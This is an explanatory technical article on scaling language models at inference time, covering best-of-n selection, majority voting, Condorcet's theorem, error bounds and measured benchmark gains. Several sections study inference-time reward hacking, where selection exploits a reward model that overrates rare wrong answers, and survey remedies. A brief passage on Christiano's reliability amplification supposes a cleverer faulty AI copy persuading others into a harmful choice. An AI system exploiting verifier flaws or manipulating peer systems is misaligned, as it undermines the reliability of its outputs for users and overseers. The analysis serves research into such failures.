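The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The quantity under the square root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers. The top answer's percentile u has density n·u^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, ln n − (n − 1)/n. Its square root, d, grows slowly, from 1.1 at 8 samples to 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000.

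Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. This is consistent with the theorem about extrapolation, because the theorem covers every possible verifier on a single question, while they averaged over many prompts and used one family of reward models. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 generation.

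Random error in the scores isn't enough to explain the decline. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has a true quality that is, on average, only 1 point above average. The highest-scoring answer will usually be worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means higher expected quality, so drawing more samples helps. As Gao and colleagues point out, a decline requires another kind of error, such as a rare answer that the verifier greatly overrates.

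More recent theory connects the best n to the reward model's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a preprint, assume that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learned from M comparisons, and a share q of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt, they prove that

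average gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2qM))),

where K is the KL divergence, about ln n − 1 for large n. Once K exceeds the second term, a larger n can't raise the bound. They therefore recommend increasing K in line with ln(qM), which means letting n grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller reward models were trained on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest gain at any n up to 8,192 grew approximately with √(ln M), though ln M fit practically as well for the smallest reward model. Under either fit, returns diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. The main experiments found the peak gain and the best n using the large model's scores, which a real user wouldn't have.

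### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to stop increasing n near the point where true quality peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds this point using answers with both verifier scores and true scores. It relies on the paper's theorem that true quality either changes in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the top 0.01% of samples by verifier score are wrong, the next 0.09% correct, the next 9.9% wrong, the next 50% correct and the rest wrong. The chance of selecting a correct answer then peaks at 67% with 3 samples, falls to about 5% with 45, and peaks again at 70% with about 2,600. A search that assumes one peak could miss the higher one.

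Khalaf and colleagues also use HedgeTune with soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is nearly random when λ is small and almost always the top-scoring candidate when λ is large. How well this works depends on how much the verifier overrates the wrong answer. If the low-scoring answers in the running example score 0, the correct ones 1 and the overrated one 2, the best λ gives 56% success with a very large pool, compared with 0% for top-score selection. If the overrated answer scored only 1.1, the best λ would give 89%.

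Another approach, proposed in *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026), is to discard every answer whose share of the samples is below a cutoff, then return the highest-scoring answer left. This removes rare answers even when the verifier scores them highly. With a cutoff of 5% and 100 samples, the overrated answer in the example survives only if it appears at least five times, which has a probability of about 5%. The filter therefore raises the chance of success from 13% to about 95%.

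Di and colleagues explain why ordinary best-of-n needs such protection. A reward model with a small average error can still be badly wrong about a few rare answers, and a large pool is likely to contain one. If the mean squared error is ε², this can cause a loss of order ε√n in the worst case.

They tested their method by having Qwen3-4B answer mathematics problems and a 7-billion-parameter reward model score the answers. On MATH-500, with 500 samples, accuracy was 83.6% for best-of-n, 86.4% for majority voting and between 86.0% and 87.4% for their method, depending on the cutoff. On harder problems from the AIME competition, best-of-n tended to become less accurate as the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000, while their method's accuracy stayed about the same from 200 samples on.

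The method's guarantee assumes one correct answer and sets the cutoff at three quarters of the model's probability of giving that answer, a probability nobody knows in advance. Like majority voting, the method needs answers that a program can compare. If 2% of samples gave the correct answer and 30% gave the wrong answer the verifier prefers, a 5% cutoff would usually remove the correct answer, and a majority vote would fail too.

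Other remedies change the scores. Averaging several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, according to the review of earlier work in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). That preprint proposes a more pessimistic way to choose among candidates with a single reward model, without retraining it.

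## When is a majority of independent answers more reliable than one?

When a question has two possible answers and each independent vote is correct with probability p, a majority is more reliable than a single vote if p is above 1/2 and less reliable if p is below 1/2. Eleven votes raise accuracy from 60% to 75% when p = 0.6, but lower it from 40% to 25% when p = 0.4. When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win with far fewer than half of the votes, as long as the model gives it more often than any other answer. Voting usually takes more samples than a perfect verifier would, and far more when the two most likely answers are nearly tied.

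### Condorcet's jury theorem

In Condorcet's theorem, a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. The group has an odd number of voters, and each independently picks the correct option with the same probability p. If 1/2 < p < 1, every two voters added make the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If 0 < p < 1/2, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and its accuracy approaches 0%.

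On a given yes/no question, samples from one model all have the same probability p of being correct, and fresh draws are independent given the question. They therefore fit these assumptions well, except that p may not be above 1/2.

To calculate the majority's accuracy, write n = 2m + 1. The majority is correct if at least m + 1 votes are correct. Exactly j votes are correct with probability C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), so

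accuracy = the sum of C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) over j from m + 1 to n.

For three votes at p = 0.6, this is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648.

| Votes | Accuracy at p = 0.6 | Accuracy at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

The two columns add up to 100% because a voter who is right 40% of the time picks the wrong option 60% of the time.

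### What two more votes change

Comparing the majority of 2m + 1 votes with the majority after two more votes shows whether extra votes make the result more or less reliable. The two new votes can change the result only if the first 2m + 1 split m + 1 to m and both new votes go to the side that is behind.

They turn a wrong majority into a correct one if exactly m of the first votes were correct and both new ones are. This has probability C(2m+1, m) p^m (1 − p)^(m+1) × p². They turn a correct majority into a wrong one if exactly m + 1 were correct and both new ones are wrong, which has probability C(2m+1, m+1) p^(m+1) (1 − p)^m × (1 − p)². The two binomial coefficients are equal, so subtracting the second probability from the first gives

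change in accuracy = C(2m+1, m+1) (p(1 − p))^(m+1) (2p − 1).

Every factor in the identity except 2p − 1 is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1, so accuracy rises if p is above 1/2, falls if p is below it, and stays the same if p is exactly 1/2. Liu (2026) uses this identity in the preprint *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* to work out how accuracy can change with n over a whole set of questions.

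At p = 0.6, going from one vote to three adds 4.8 percentage points, going from three to five adds 3.5, and going from five to seven adds 2.8. Each increase is less than 4p(1 − p) times the previous one. At p = 0.9, where 4p(1 − p) is 0.36, the same steps add 7.2, 1.9 and 0.6 points.

If a coin toss settles ties, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as one vote fewer, so the extra vote is wasted. For example, adding a fourth vote to three matters only if it turns a 2–1 result into a tie, and it does this to correct majorities as often as to wrong ones.

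### How many votes are enough

The identity shows that accuracy keeps rising when p is above 1/2, but not how fast it approaches 100%. Hoeffding's bound does:

error ≤ e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²).

The preprint *Odds Law* (2026) derives this from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For votes there is a more elementary proof. Any particular sequence of n votes with j correct has probability p^j (1 − p)^(n−j). If the majority is wrong, j is below n/2, and since p is greater than 1 − p, the probability of the sequence is at most (p(1 − p))^(n/2). Exactly half of the 2^n possible sequences have a wrong majority, so

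error ≤ ½ (4p(1 − p))^(n/2).

4p(1 − p) equals 1 − (2p − 1)², which is at most e^(−(2p − 1)²). Substituting this gives a bound half the size of Hoeffding's. If p is below 1/2, swapping right and wrong in the proof shows that accuracy is at most e^(−2n(1/2 − p)²).

Setting Hoeffding's bound equal to 1% gives n = ln 100 / (2(p − 1/2)²). The table compares this with the number of votes actually needed and the number of samples a perfect verifier needs.

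| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes sufficient by Hoeffding's bound | 15 | 231 | about 23,000 |
| Votes needed for 1% error | 5 | about 130 | about 13,500 |
| Samples needed with a perfect verifier | 2 | 6 | 7 |

If the probability p that an answer is correct falls from 0.6 to 0.51, a perfect verifier needs one more sample to stay equally reliable, while a majority vote needs about a hundred times as many. The verifier needs only one correct answer, and correct answers are almost as common at 0.51 as at 0.6. A majority vote succeeds only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. Over n votes, the expected lead of correct answers is n(2p − 1), but the random variation in that lead is about √n. At p = 0.51, a hundred votes give an expected lead of 2 and a typical variation of 10, so the result is little better than a coin toss. Ten thousand votes give an expected lead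 of 200 and a variation of 100. The expected lead exceeds the variation once n is above about 1/(2p − 1)², so halving the distance between p and 1/2 quadruples the number of votes required.

### Reading a divided vote

A reliable majority is often not unanimous. The preprint *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) treats repeated samples and panels of models as independent advisers. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is correct in more than 99.999% of cases, but in about 61% of cases there are at least two advisers on each side.

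The margin shows how far to trust a particular result. Suppose a votes go to one answer and b to the other, with a larger than b. The probability of this split with the majority correct is C(n, a) p^a (1 − p)^b, and with the majority wrong it is C(n, a) p^b (1 − p)^a. The odds that the majority is correct are therefore

(p/(1 − p))^(a−b),

which depend on the difference between a and b but not on the total. At p = 0.7, an 8–6 result gives odds of 5.4 to 1, or 84.5%, exactly as two votes that agree would. Sasahara and colleagues point out that before anyone sees the votes, a majority of 14 such advisers has a 93.8% chance of being correct, so it is reasonable to trust a narrow result less. The calculation requires knowing p for that question. If p is 0.3 instead of 0.7, the majority in an 8–6 vote is wrong with the same 84.5% probability.

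### More than two possible answers

Suppose a question has eight possible answers, and the model gives the correct one 30% of the time and each of the seven wrong ones 10% of the time. With many votes, an answer almost never gets more than half of them, so a strict majority vote would nearly always return no answer. A plurality vote, with ties broken at random, is correct 34% of the time with 3 votes, 43% with 5 and 60% with 11, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of votes grows.

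What counts is the lead. Let u be the probability of the correct answer, v the probability of the most common wrong answer, Δ = u − v the lead, and K the number of possible answers. If Δ is positive,

error ≤ (K − 1) e^(−nΔ²/2).

For the proof, take one wrong answer with probability w. Score each vote +1 if it names that answer, −1 if it names the correct one and 0 otherwise, and let S be the total score. The wrong answer can win only if S is at least 0. In that case e^(λS) is at least 1 for any positive λ, so the probability that S is at least 0 can't exceed the expected value of e^(λS). Because the votes are independent, this expected value is the n-th power of its value for one vote, which is

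1 − u − w + we^λ + ue^(−λ).

Choosing e^λ = √(u/w) reduces this to 1 − (√u − √w)². (If w = 0, the answer can't win.) The wrong answer therefore wins with probability at most e^(−n(√u − √w)²), which is largest for the most common wrong answer. Adding up over all K − 1 wrong answers gives

error ≤ (K − 1) e^(−n(√u − √v)²).

Since √u − √v = Δ/(√u + √v) and (√u + √v)² is at most 2, the exponent has magnitude at least nΔ²/2, which gives the simpler bound.

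The preprint *BARS* (2026) derives the simpler bound directly from Hoeffding's inequality, while *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses the argument above. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) states the sharper bound and its converse. When a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, accuracy is at most e^(−n(√v − √u)²), so it approaches 0 as n grows.

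In the example, the simpler bound guarantees 99% accuracy with 328 votes and the sharper one with 123. A normal approximation suggests that about 80 are enough. With a perfect verifier, 13 samples would be enough.

Under the sharper bound, the same lead also requires fewer votes when both leading answers are rare, because a smaller share of the votes then adds random variation to the gap between them. If the correct answer has 51% and its only rival 49%, both bounds require about 23,000 votes. If the correct answer has 3% and 97 wrong answers have 1% each, the lead is again two points, but the sharper bound requires only about 1,700.

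Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that, when the correct answer's probability exceeds its closest rival's by Δ, voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples, while best-of-n with a verifier that always scores the correct answer highest needs on the order of 1/Δ. Both figures describe the worst question with that lead, and the worst question differs between the two methods. Best-of-n needs about 1/Δ samples when the correct answer's own probability is barely above Δ. Its rivals are then so rare that voting also needs far fewer than 1/Δ² samples. Voting needs about 1/Δ² samples when two answers nearly split the vote, and best-of-n with a perfect verifier then needs only a handful. The number of votes that Huang and colleagues call sufficient also omits the factor K − 1, which the proof above needs.

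### Error reduction in randomised algorithms

Computer scientists have long used majority votes to make randomised algorithms more reliable. These algorithms make random choices as they run, so they can give different answers to the same input. BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) is the class of yes/no problems that some randomised algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The algorithm's running time must grow no faster than a power of the input's length.

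An error rate of one in three would be too high for practical use, but repetition can make it as small as needed. If someone runs the algorithm k times with fresh random choices and takes the majority answer, the probability of error is at most e^(−2k(1/6)²) = e^(−k/18), by Hoeffding's bound. About 370 runs reduce this bound to about one in a billion. Replacing the 2/3 in the definition with any other fixed number between 1/2 and 1 would therefore define the same class of problems.

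Some randomised algorithms err in only one direction. For example, they may sometimes answer "no" when the truth is "yes", but never the reverse. A single "yes" is then certain to be correct, so one correct answer among the repeated runs is enough, as it is with a perfect verifier.

The guarantee for BPP covers every input, because the only randomness is in the algorithm's own choices. A language model that is right two thirds of the time on a benchmark has no such guarantee for each question. It may always answer two thirds of the questions correctly and always get the rest wrong, in which case taking more votes would not improve its accuracy.

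### Reliability amplification

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a related method, reliability amplification, for AI systems that almost always behave well but occasionally fail. He was studying how to build a capable system out of many calls to a weaker one. If one bad call can ruin the result, such a system fails more often than a single call does, and repeating the construction raises the failure rate further. Reliability amplification is meant to lower the failure rate between repetitions.

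In the simplest version, three copies of the system discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for the proposals it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, at least two of the three fail with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. For ε = 1%, that is about 0.03%. This is the best case, since it requires two good copies to outvote a bad one every time.

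Christiano set out several conditions for a majority vote to be more reliable than a single answer. One is that the copies of the system that give good answers must be able to agree. An ordinary computation has one correct result, but a request for advice may have many acceptable answers. In his example, a system picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the good copies can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting can't single out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

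Plain voting can do worse than this when acceptable answers split the vote. The preprint *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) gives a general condition for this. Suppose 80% of a model's samples are valid, spread evenly over five different answers, and the other 20% all give the same invalid answer. Each valid answer then gets 16% of the samples on average, so the invalid one is almost certain to win when n is large. A verifier that recognised valid answers would fail only if all n samples were invalid, which has probability 0.2^n.

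The copies also need roughly equal abilities. With three copies, the chance that at least one is bad is almost 3ε, compared with ε for a single copy, and a bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could persuade them to make a harmful choice. Sequences of decisions are harder still. If the vote selects one copy's opening move and only that copy understands the plan behind it, the others can't take over when that copy fails later, so the copies would need to develop a shared plan. Discussion also leaves each copy less time to think about the decision itself.

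Finally, failures have to be rare on each input. If the system nearly always fails on a particular input, the copies fail together and voting makes the failure more certain. Christiano treats such inputs as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

### Measured gains from voting

In the original self-consistency experiments by Wang and colleagues, the benefit of voting varied among models from 2022 and earlier. On GSM8K, PaLM gained 17.9 percentage points from 40 votes, and a version of GPT-3 trained on code rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. LaMDA, an older Google model, rose from 17.1% to 27.7%, and the much smaller UL2 rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. On yes/no questions about whether a coin ends up heads, UL2 scored 50.4% with one answer and 50.5% with a vote. The theorem predicts no gain when p is 1/2 on every question, but the result would look similar if questions with p above 1/2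 balanced those with p below it.

A more recent model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, also gained a lot from a plain vote. It is an open model that doesn't produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on a different method, measured the vote as a baseline.

| Benchmark | One answer | Vote over 50 samples |
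|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 66.6% | 92.1% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 49.8% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.4% |

Both studies produced the single answer by always taking the most likely next token, so comparing it with 40 or 50 samples changed how tokens were chosen as well as the number of answers. Dufour and colleagues also limited answers to 2,048 tokens on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. Raising that limit from 1,024 had already improved single answers, so some of the remaining room for improvement may be due to the limit.

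Voting adds less accuracy to models that reason at length before answering. In the September 2026 preprint *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi drew eight samples per problem from each of eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. But the reasoning models were already about 95% accurate without voting, which left little room for improvement, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On four other benchmarks, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'.

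Two of the models, both from the Qwen3 family, can answer with or without reasoning, so Althoubi compared each model's answers in both modes. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike, which shrinks the correct answer's lead when they concentrate on one alternative. For the smaller model on MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. But reasoning also made wrong answers less common. Averaged over both models and all five benchmarks, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% without reasoning to 14% with it.

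In the same data, when most of the eight samples were correct, the vote returned a wrong answer on at most 0.2% of problems. When only a minority were correct, the correct answer could still win by plurality, and it did so 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. A lower rate for reasoning models would be expected if reasoning concentrates errors, but the difference isn't statistically significant. These results are for eight votes, and the gains might differ with more.

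Weighting the votes hasn't helped much. In theory, when independent voters choose between two answers, the best rule weights each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is that voter's accuracy. These weights matter when voters differ in accuracy. If one voter has p = 0.9 and two have p = 0.6, a simple majority is right 79% of the time, while the best weights let the first voter outvote the other two, which raises accuracy to 90%. Samples from one model all have the same p on a given question, so they should be weighted equally unless something about a particular answer shows that it is more likely to be correct.

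Giving more weight to answers the model is confident in doesn't seem to make voting much more reliable. Wang and colleagues weighted each of PaLM's answers by its average probability per token and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for equal weights. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by signs of confidence on every combination of model and benchmark, and none of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement over a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes had the same outcome 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56% of the time.

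## What happens when the most common answer is wrong?

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, adding votes pushes the accuracy of the vote towards 0, even as the chance that at least one sample is correct rises towards 1. Over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy therefore levels off at the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, gave at least one correct answer to 88% of the problems in MATH-500, but its voting accuracy levelled off at 45%.

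### Why a vote settles on the most common answer

With enough votes, the winner is almost always the model's most common answer, because each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of producing it. Bay and Yearick prove this with the law of large numbers, and *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves it with Hoeffding's inequality. Both proofs hold whether or not the most common answer is correct.

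The winner also stops changing. *Best-of-∞* (2025) shows this by adding up the error bounds for every later number of votes. The total is finite and shrinks as voting goes on. On a yes/no question with p = 0.3, for example, the chance that the correct answer ever ties the wrong one after 101 votes is below 1%.

As the number of votes grows, accuracy on each question approaches 1 if the correct answer is the most common and 0 if a wrong answer is more common. A benchmark's accuracy, which is the average over its questions, therefore approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct, leaving aside exact ties. Only changing the model, the prompt or the sampling settings can change this limit.

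### A mixture of easy and hard questions

Suppose a benchmark consists of yes/no questions. On 60% of them the model is correct with probability 0.8, and on the other 40% with probability 0.3.

| Votes | Accuracy where p = 0.8 | Accuracy where p = 0.3 | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.4% | 85.8% |
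| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.0% | 93.3% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 63.0% | 96.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 62.4% | 99.2% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 2.6% | 61.0% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 60.0% | over 99.9% |

Overall accuracy peaks at five votes and then sinks back to 60%, the share of questions with p above 1/2. (The high coverage means little here, because a model covers any yes/no question once it has given both answers.)

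The curve turns because the two groups settle at different speeds. By the identity in the previous section, going from 2k − 1 votes to 2k + 1 changes accuracy on a question in proportion to (p(1 − p))^k (2p − 1). After weighting by the size of each group, the gain on the easy questions divided by the loss on the hard ones is

(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.16^k) / (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.21^k) = 2.25 × 0.762^k.

This ratio is 1.71 for the first step, 1.31 for the second and 0.995 for the third, so the step from five votes to seven is the first to lower overall accuracy, though by less than 0.01 percentage points. Later steps lower it more, because by then the vote already gets most of the easy questions right, while accuracy on the hard ones, whose p is closer to 1/2, is still falling.

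The same reasoning covers any mixture of two groups of questions, one with p above 1/2 and one with p below it. Whether accuracy rises or falls at first depends on whether the gain in the first group is larger than the loss in the second. Whether it rises or falls later depends on which group's p is closer to 1/2. If both are equally far from 1/2, accuracy never changes direction as more answers are drawn.

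| | Hard questions closer to 1/2 | Easy questions closer to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Going from one vote to three helps | Rises, then falls | Rises throughout |
| Going from one vote to three hurts | Falls throughout | Falls, then rises |

### Voting curves that rise and then fall

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* after seeing such curves in experiments with GPT-3.5. They tested the model on four sets of multiple-choice questions and averaged their results over 1,000 runs. On high-school physics questions, accuracy rose with the first few votes and then fell. When they separated the questions by difficulty, extra votes raised accuracy on the easy ones and lowered it on the hard ones.

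They also derived a formula for the best number of votes in a mixture of two groups. For the mixture above, it gives 5.96, which fits the near-tie between five votes and seven. However, their theorem about which mixtures produce which shapes is wrong as printed, because it implies that accuracy in this mixture should rise with every extra pair of votes.

In a second method they tested, the model first checks each answer, and the vote counts only the answers it accepts. If it accepts none, the vote counts them all. On the same physics questions, this method's accuracy fell at first and then rose. With enough samples, the winner is now the most common answer among those accepted. Suppose 30% of samples are correct and 70% give the same wrong answer. If the filter accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the accepted correct answers make up 27% of all samples and the accepted wrong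 ones 21%, so the correct answer wins with enough samples.

A stronger model can show the same decline. In the preprint *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied majority voting to Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions to three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with up to 30 solutions per vote. Accuracy on two of the problems rose and then levelled off. On problem 3 it fell steadily, because the model gave the wrong answer, 2, more often than the correct answer, 4. This pulled down the average accuracy across the three problems once each vote included more than 15 solutions.

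The experiment was small, with five trials per problem and a temperature of only 0.1. In another comparison on problem 3, a single solution and a vote among 15 were each correct in one trial out of five, while repeatedly revising the model's own solution was correct in three. Unlike drawing more votes from the same prompt, revision can change which answer the model gives most often. Five trials are too few to show that it did so here.

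### Why a few points don't determine the rest of the curve

Real benchmarks contain more than two kinds of question. Liu works out every possible voting curve for questions with two answers. The analysis starts from the fact that a question with success rate p and one with success rate 1 − p have an average accuracy of exactly 50% at every odd number of votes. Such pairs cancel out, so the curve depends only on the difference, at each distance from 1/2, between the share of questions above 1/2 and the share below it.

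Liu proves that these imbalances and the whole curve determine each other. Two different benchmarks can therefore have identical curves. If half of the questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, accuracy stays at 50% regardless of the number of votes, just as it would if every question had p = 0.5. The 60/40 mixture above has no pair of p values that add up to 1, as 0.9 and 0.1 do, so no other mixture gives the same curve.

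Accuracy never falls as more answers are drawn if, at every distance from 1/2, at least as many questions have success rates above 1/2 as below it. Overall accuracy can therefore rise steadily even while voting lowers accuracy on many individual questions. With other mixtures of questions, accuracy can switch between rising and falling, and it can do so infinitely often if the number of different success rates is unlimited. Even then, the sizes of all the rises and falls add up to at most 50 percentage points.

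The table shows five of Liu's examples, which all have 75% accuracy with one vote.

| Success rates | Accuracy with 5 votes | Limit | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of questions at 1, 25% at 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | Constant |
| 67% at 1, 33% at 0.25 | 70.1% | 66.7% | Falls |
| 70% at 0.9, 30% at 0.4 | 78.9% | 70.0% | Rises up to 5 votes, then falls |
| 58% at 1, 21% at 0.6, 21% at 0.2 | 73.8% | 79.2% | Falls up to 5 votes, then rises |
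| 49% at 1, 51% at 0.51 | 75.4% | 100% | Rises very slowly |

In the third and fourth examples, anyone who stopped at five votes would draw the wrong conclusion about large n. In the last example, accuracy is only about 79% after 101 votes.

Measuring accuracy at a finite set of vote counts doesn't determine the limit it approaches as the number of votes grows. If every question has p = 0.501, accuracy approaches 100%, and if every question has p = 0.499, it approaches 0%. With 101 votes, accuracy on these two benchmarks differs by less than two percentage points. As with coverage, collecting more questions doesn't reveal the limit, because J answers per question generally determine accuracy only for up to J votes.

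Accuracy approaches its limit more slowly when more questions have a success rate p near 1/2. If every p is at least δ away from 1/2, accuracy with n votes is within e^(−2nδ²) of the limit. If success rates are spread smoothly across 1/2, the gap may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

### The measured gap between coverage and voting

With three or more possible answers, the accuracy of voting depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on p. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.4. If all the wrong samples agree, a vote among three samples is correct 35.2% of the time, and accuracy approaches 0 as n grows. If there are instead two wrong answers, each with probability 0.3, a vote among three is correct 42.4% of the time, and accuracy approaches 100% as n grows.

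Bay and Yearick measured how much this matters using the log described earlier, in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered each MATH-500 problem 256 times per session. A single sample was correct about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% with about 64 samples and changed little after that, while coverage rose to 88%. So on 43% of the problems, the model produced a correct answer but the vote returned a wrong one.

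If each problem had only two possible answers, the limit would be the share of problems with p above 1/2. In this log, that share was 20%. The other 25 percentage points came from problems on which most samples were wrong but their wrong answers varied, so the correct answer was still the most common.

Bay and Yearick measured how spread out the answers were by taking the reciprocal of the probability that two random samples for the same problem match. If a model gave 13 different answers equally often, the result would be 13. The median for these problems was about 13, so on a typical problem two samples matched only about 8% of the time.

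The gap was smaller on GSM8K. Bay and Yearick took the votes from the public logs of Brown and colleagues, which contain 10,000 answers per problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct in 77% of single samples, and voting levelled off at 87%, while coverage reached 100%. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, voting raised accuracy from 93% to 97%. Bay and Yearick gave no voting figure for the MATH problems in the same logs because their program couldn't reliably extract the final answers.

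All three models date from 2024, so the sizes of these gaps may not apply to current models. Coverage also counts correct final answers that a model reached through faulty reasoning, and such answers become more likely over thousands of attempts, so even a perfect check of the whole solution might not close the entire gap.

### Questions with many valid answers

As the previous section noted, voting can also fail when most samples are valid, because several valid answers split the vote. If a share r of the samples is valid and spread evenly over M different answers, while the rest all give the same invalid answer, the invalid answer wins in the long run if

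M > r/(1 − r).

Majority voting can choose an invalid answer even when 60% of samples are valid. If the valid samples split evenly between two answers, each gets 30% of the votes, and a single invalid answer with the other 40% wins.

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* studies questions about cause and effect that may have several valid answers. In a typical problem, the model is shown which variables influence which and must name any set of variables that a researcher could control for to isolate one effect. An invalid answer was the sole most common answer in 226 (39%) of the 576 groups of samples that contained at least one valid answer. This figure doesn't separate cases in which valid answers split the vote from cases in which they were rare.

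For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the task, voting was correct 32.5% of the time with 16 samples and no more often with 32. Using a program to check each answer against the rules of causal inference raised accuracy from 20.6% with one sample to 57.9% with 32. The comparison favours the program because the researchers graded the answers by the same rules, but it confirms that the samples contained many valid answers that voting did not select.

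The researchers also tried giving credit for partial agreement by choosing the set of variables that overlapped most, on average, with the other sampled sets. This helped only a little, changing accuracy by between −1.4 and +2.7 percentage points compared with an ordinary vote across eight models or versions of models. Overlap is a poor guide here because adding or removing one variable can make a valid set invalid.

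### Can more varied sampling raise the limit?

More varied sampling raises the limit only if it makes the correct answer the most common one on more questions. Changing the temperature can't do this if the model answers in a single token without reasoning first, because temperature doesn't affect which token is most likely.

Reasoning makes a difference because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Suppose the first token decides between five approaches. One has probability 0.4 and leads to a wrong answer, and the other four have probability 0.15 each and lead to the correct one. At a temperature of 1, the correct answer gets 60% of the votes. At 0.5, the model chooses the wrong approach 64% of the time, so the wrong answer wins the vote. A higher temperature helps here, but it also makes mistakes more likely in later steps.

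Varying the prompt can help when different prompts favor different wrong answers. Suppose two prompts each produce the correct answer 40% of the time. The first produces wrong answer X 50% of the time and wrong answer Y 10% of the time, while the second does the reverse. A vote using either prompt alone settles on a wrong answer. If half of the votes come from each prompt, X and Y get 30% each and the correct answer wins with 40%.

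Mixing prompts doesn't help if they all favour the same wrong answer, which is always the case on a yes/no question when each prompt gives the correct answer less than half the time. Mixing can also make the vote fail when one of the prompts would have succeeded alone. If one prompt gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the other 20%, and all other votes go to one wrong answer, an equal mixture gives the correct answer only 40% of the time.

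Varied prompts have improved coverage more clearly than they have improved the results of voting. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) added different suggested ideas to the prompts for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. With ideas from four models, coverage with 100 samples rose from 73% to 79% on MATH and from 78.5% to 87% on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions. With majority voting on MATH, varied prompts gave no consistent improvement over repeating the same prompt.

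*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a preprint about a mathematics competition for AI systems, reports a more negative result for varying the prompts to stop votes from sharing the same errors. In more than 23 experiments with three models and 50 olympiad-level problems, this was "redundant at best, harmful at worst". Changing the prompts moved the score by at most about two points in either direction, while the choice of model made a difference of eight points with the same number of votes. The report's explanation is that sampling at a high temperature already varied the answers enough. The best voting run still scored six points below coverage with 20 samples, so there was room for improvement that the varied prompts didn't capture. With only 50 problems, though, the experiments could easily have missed a small benefit.

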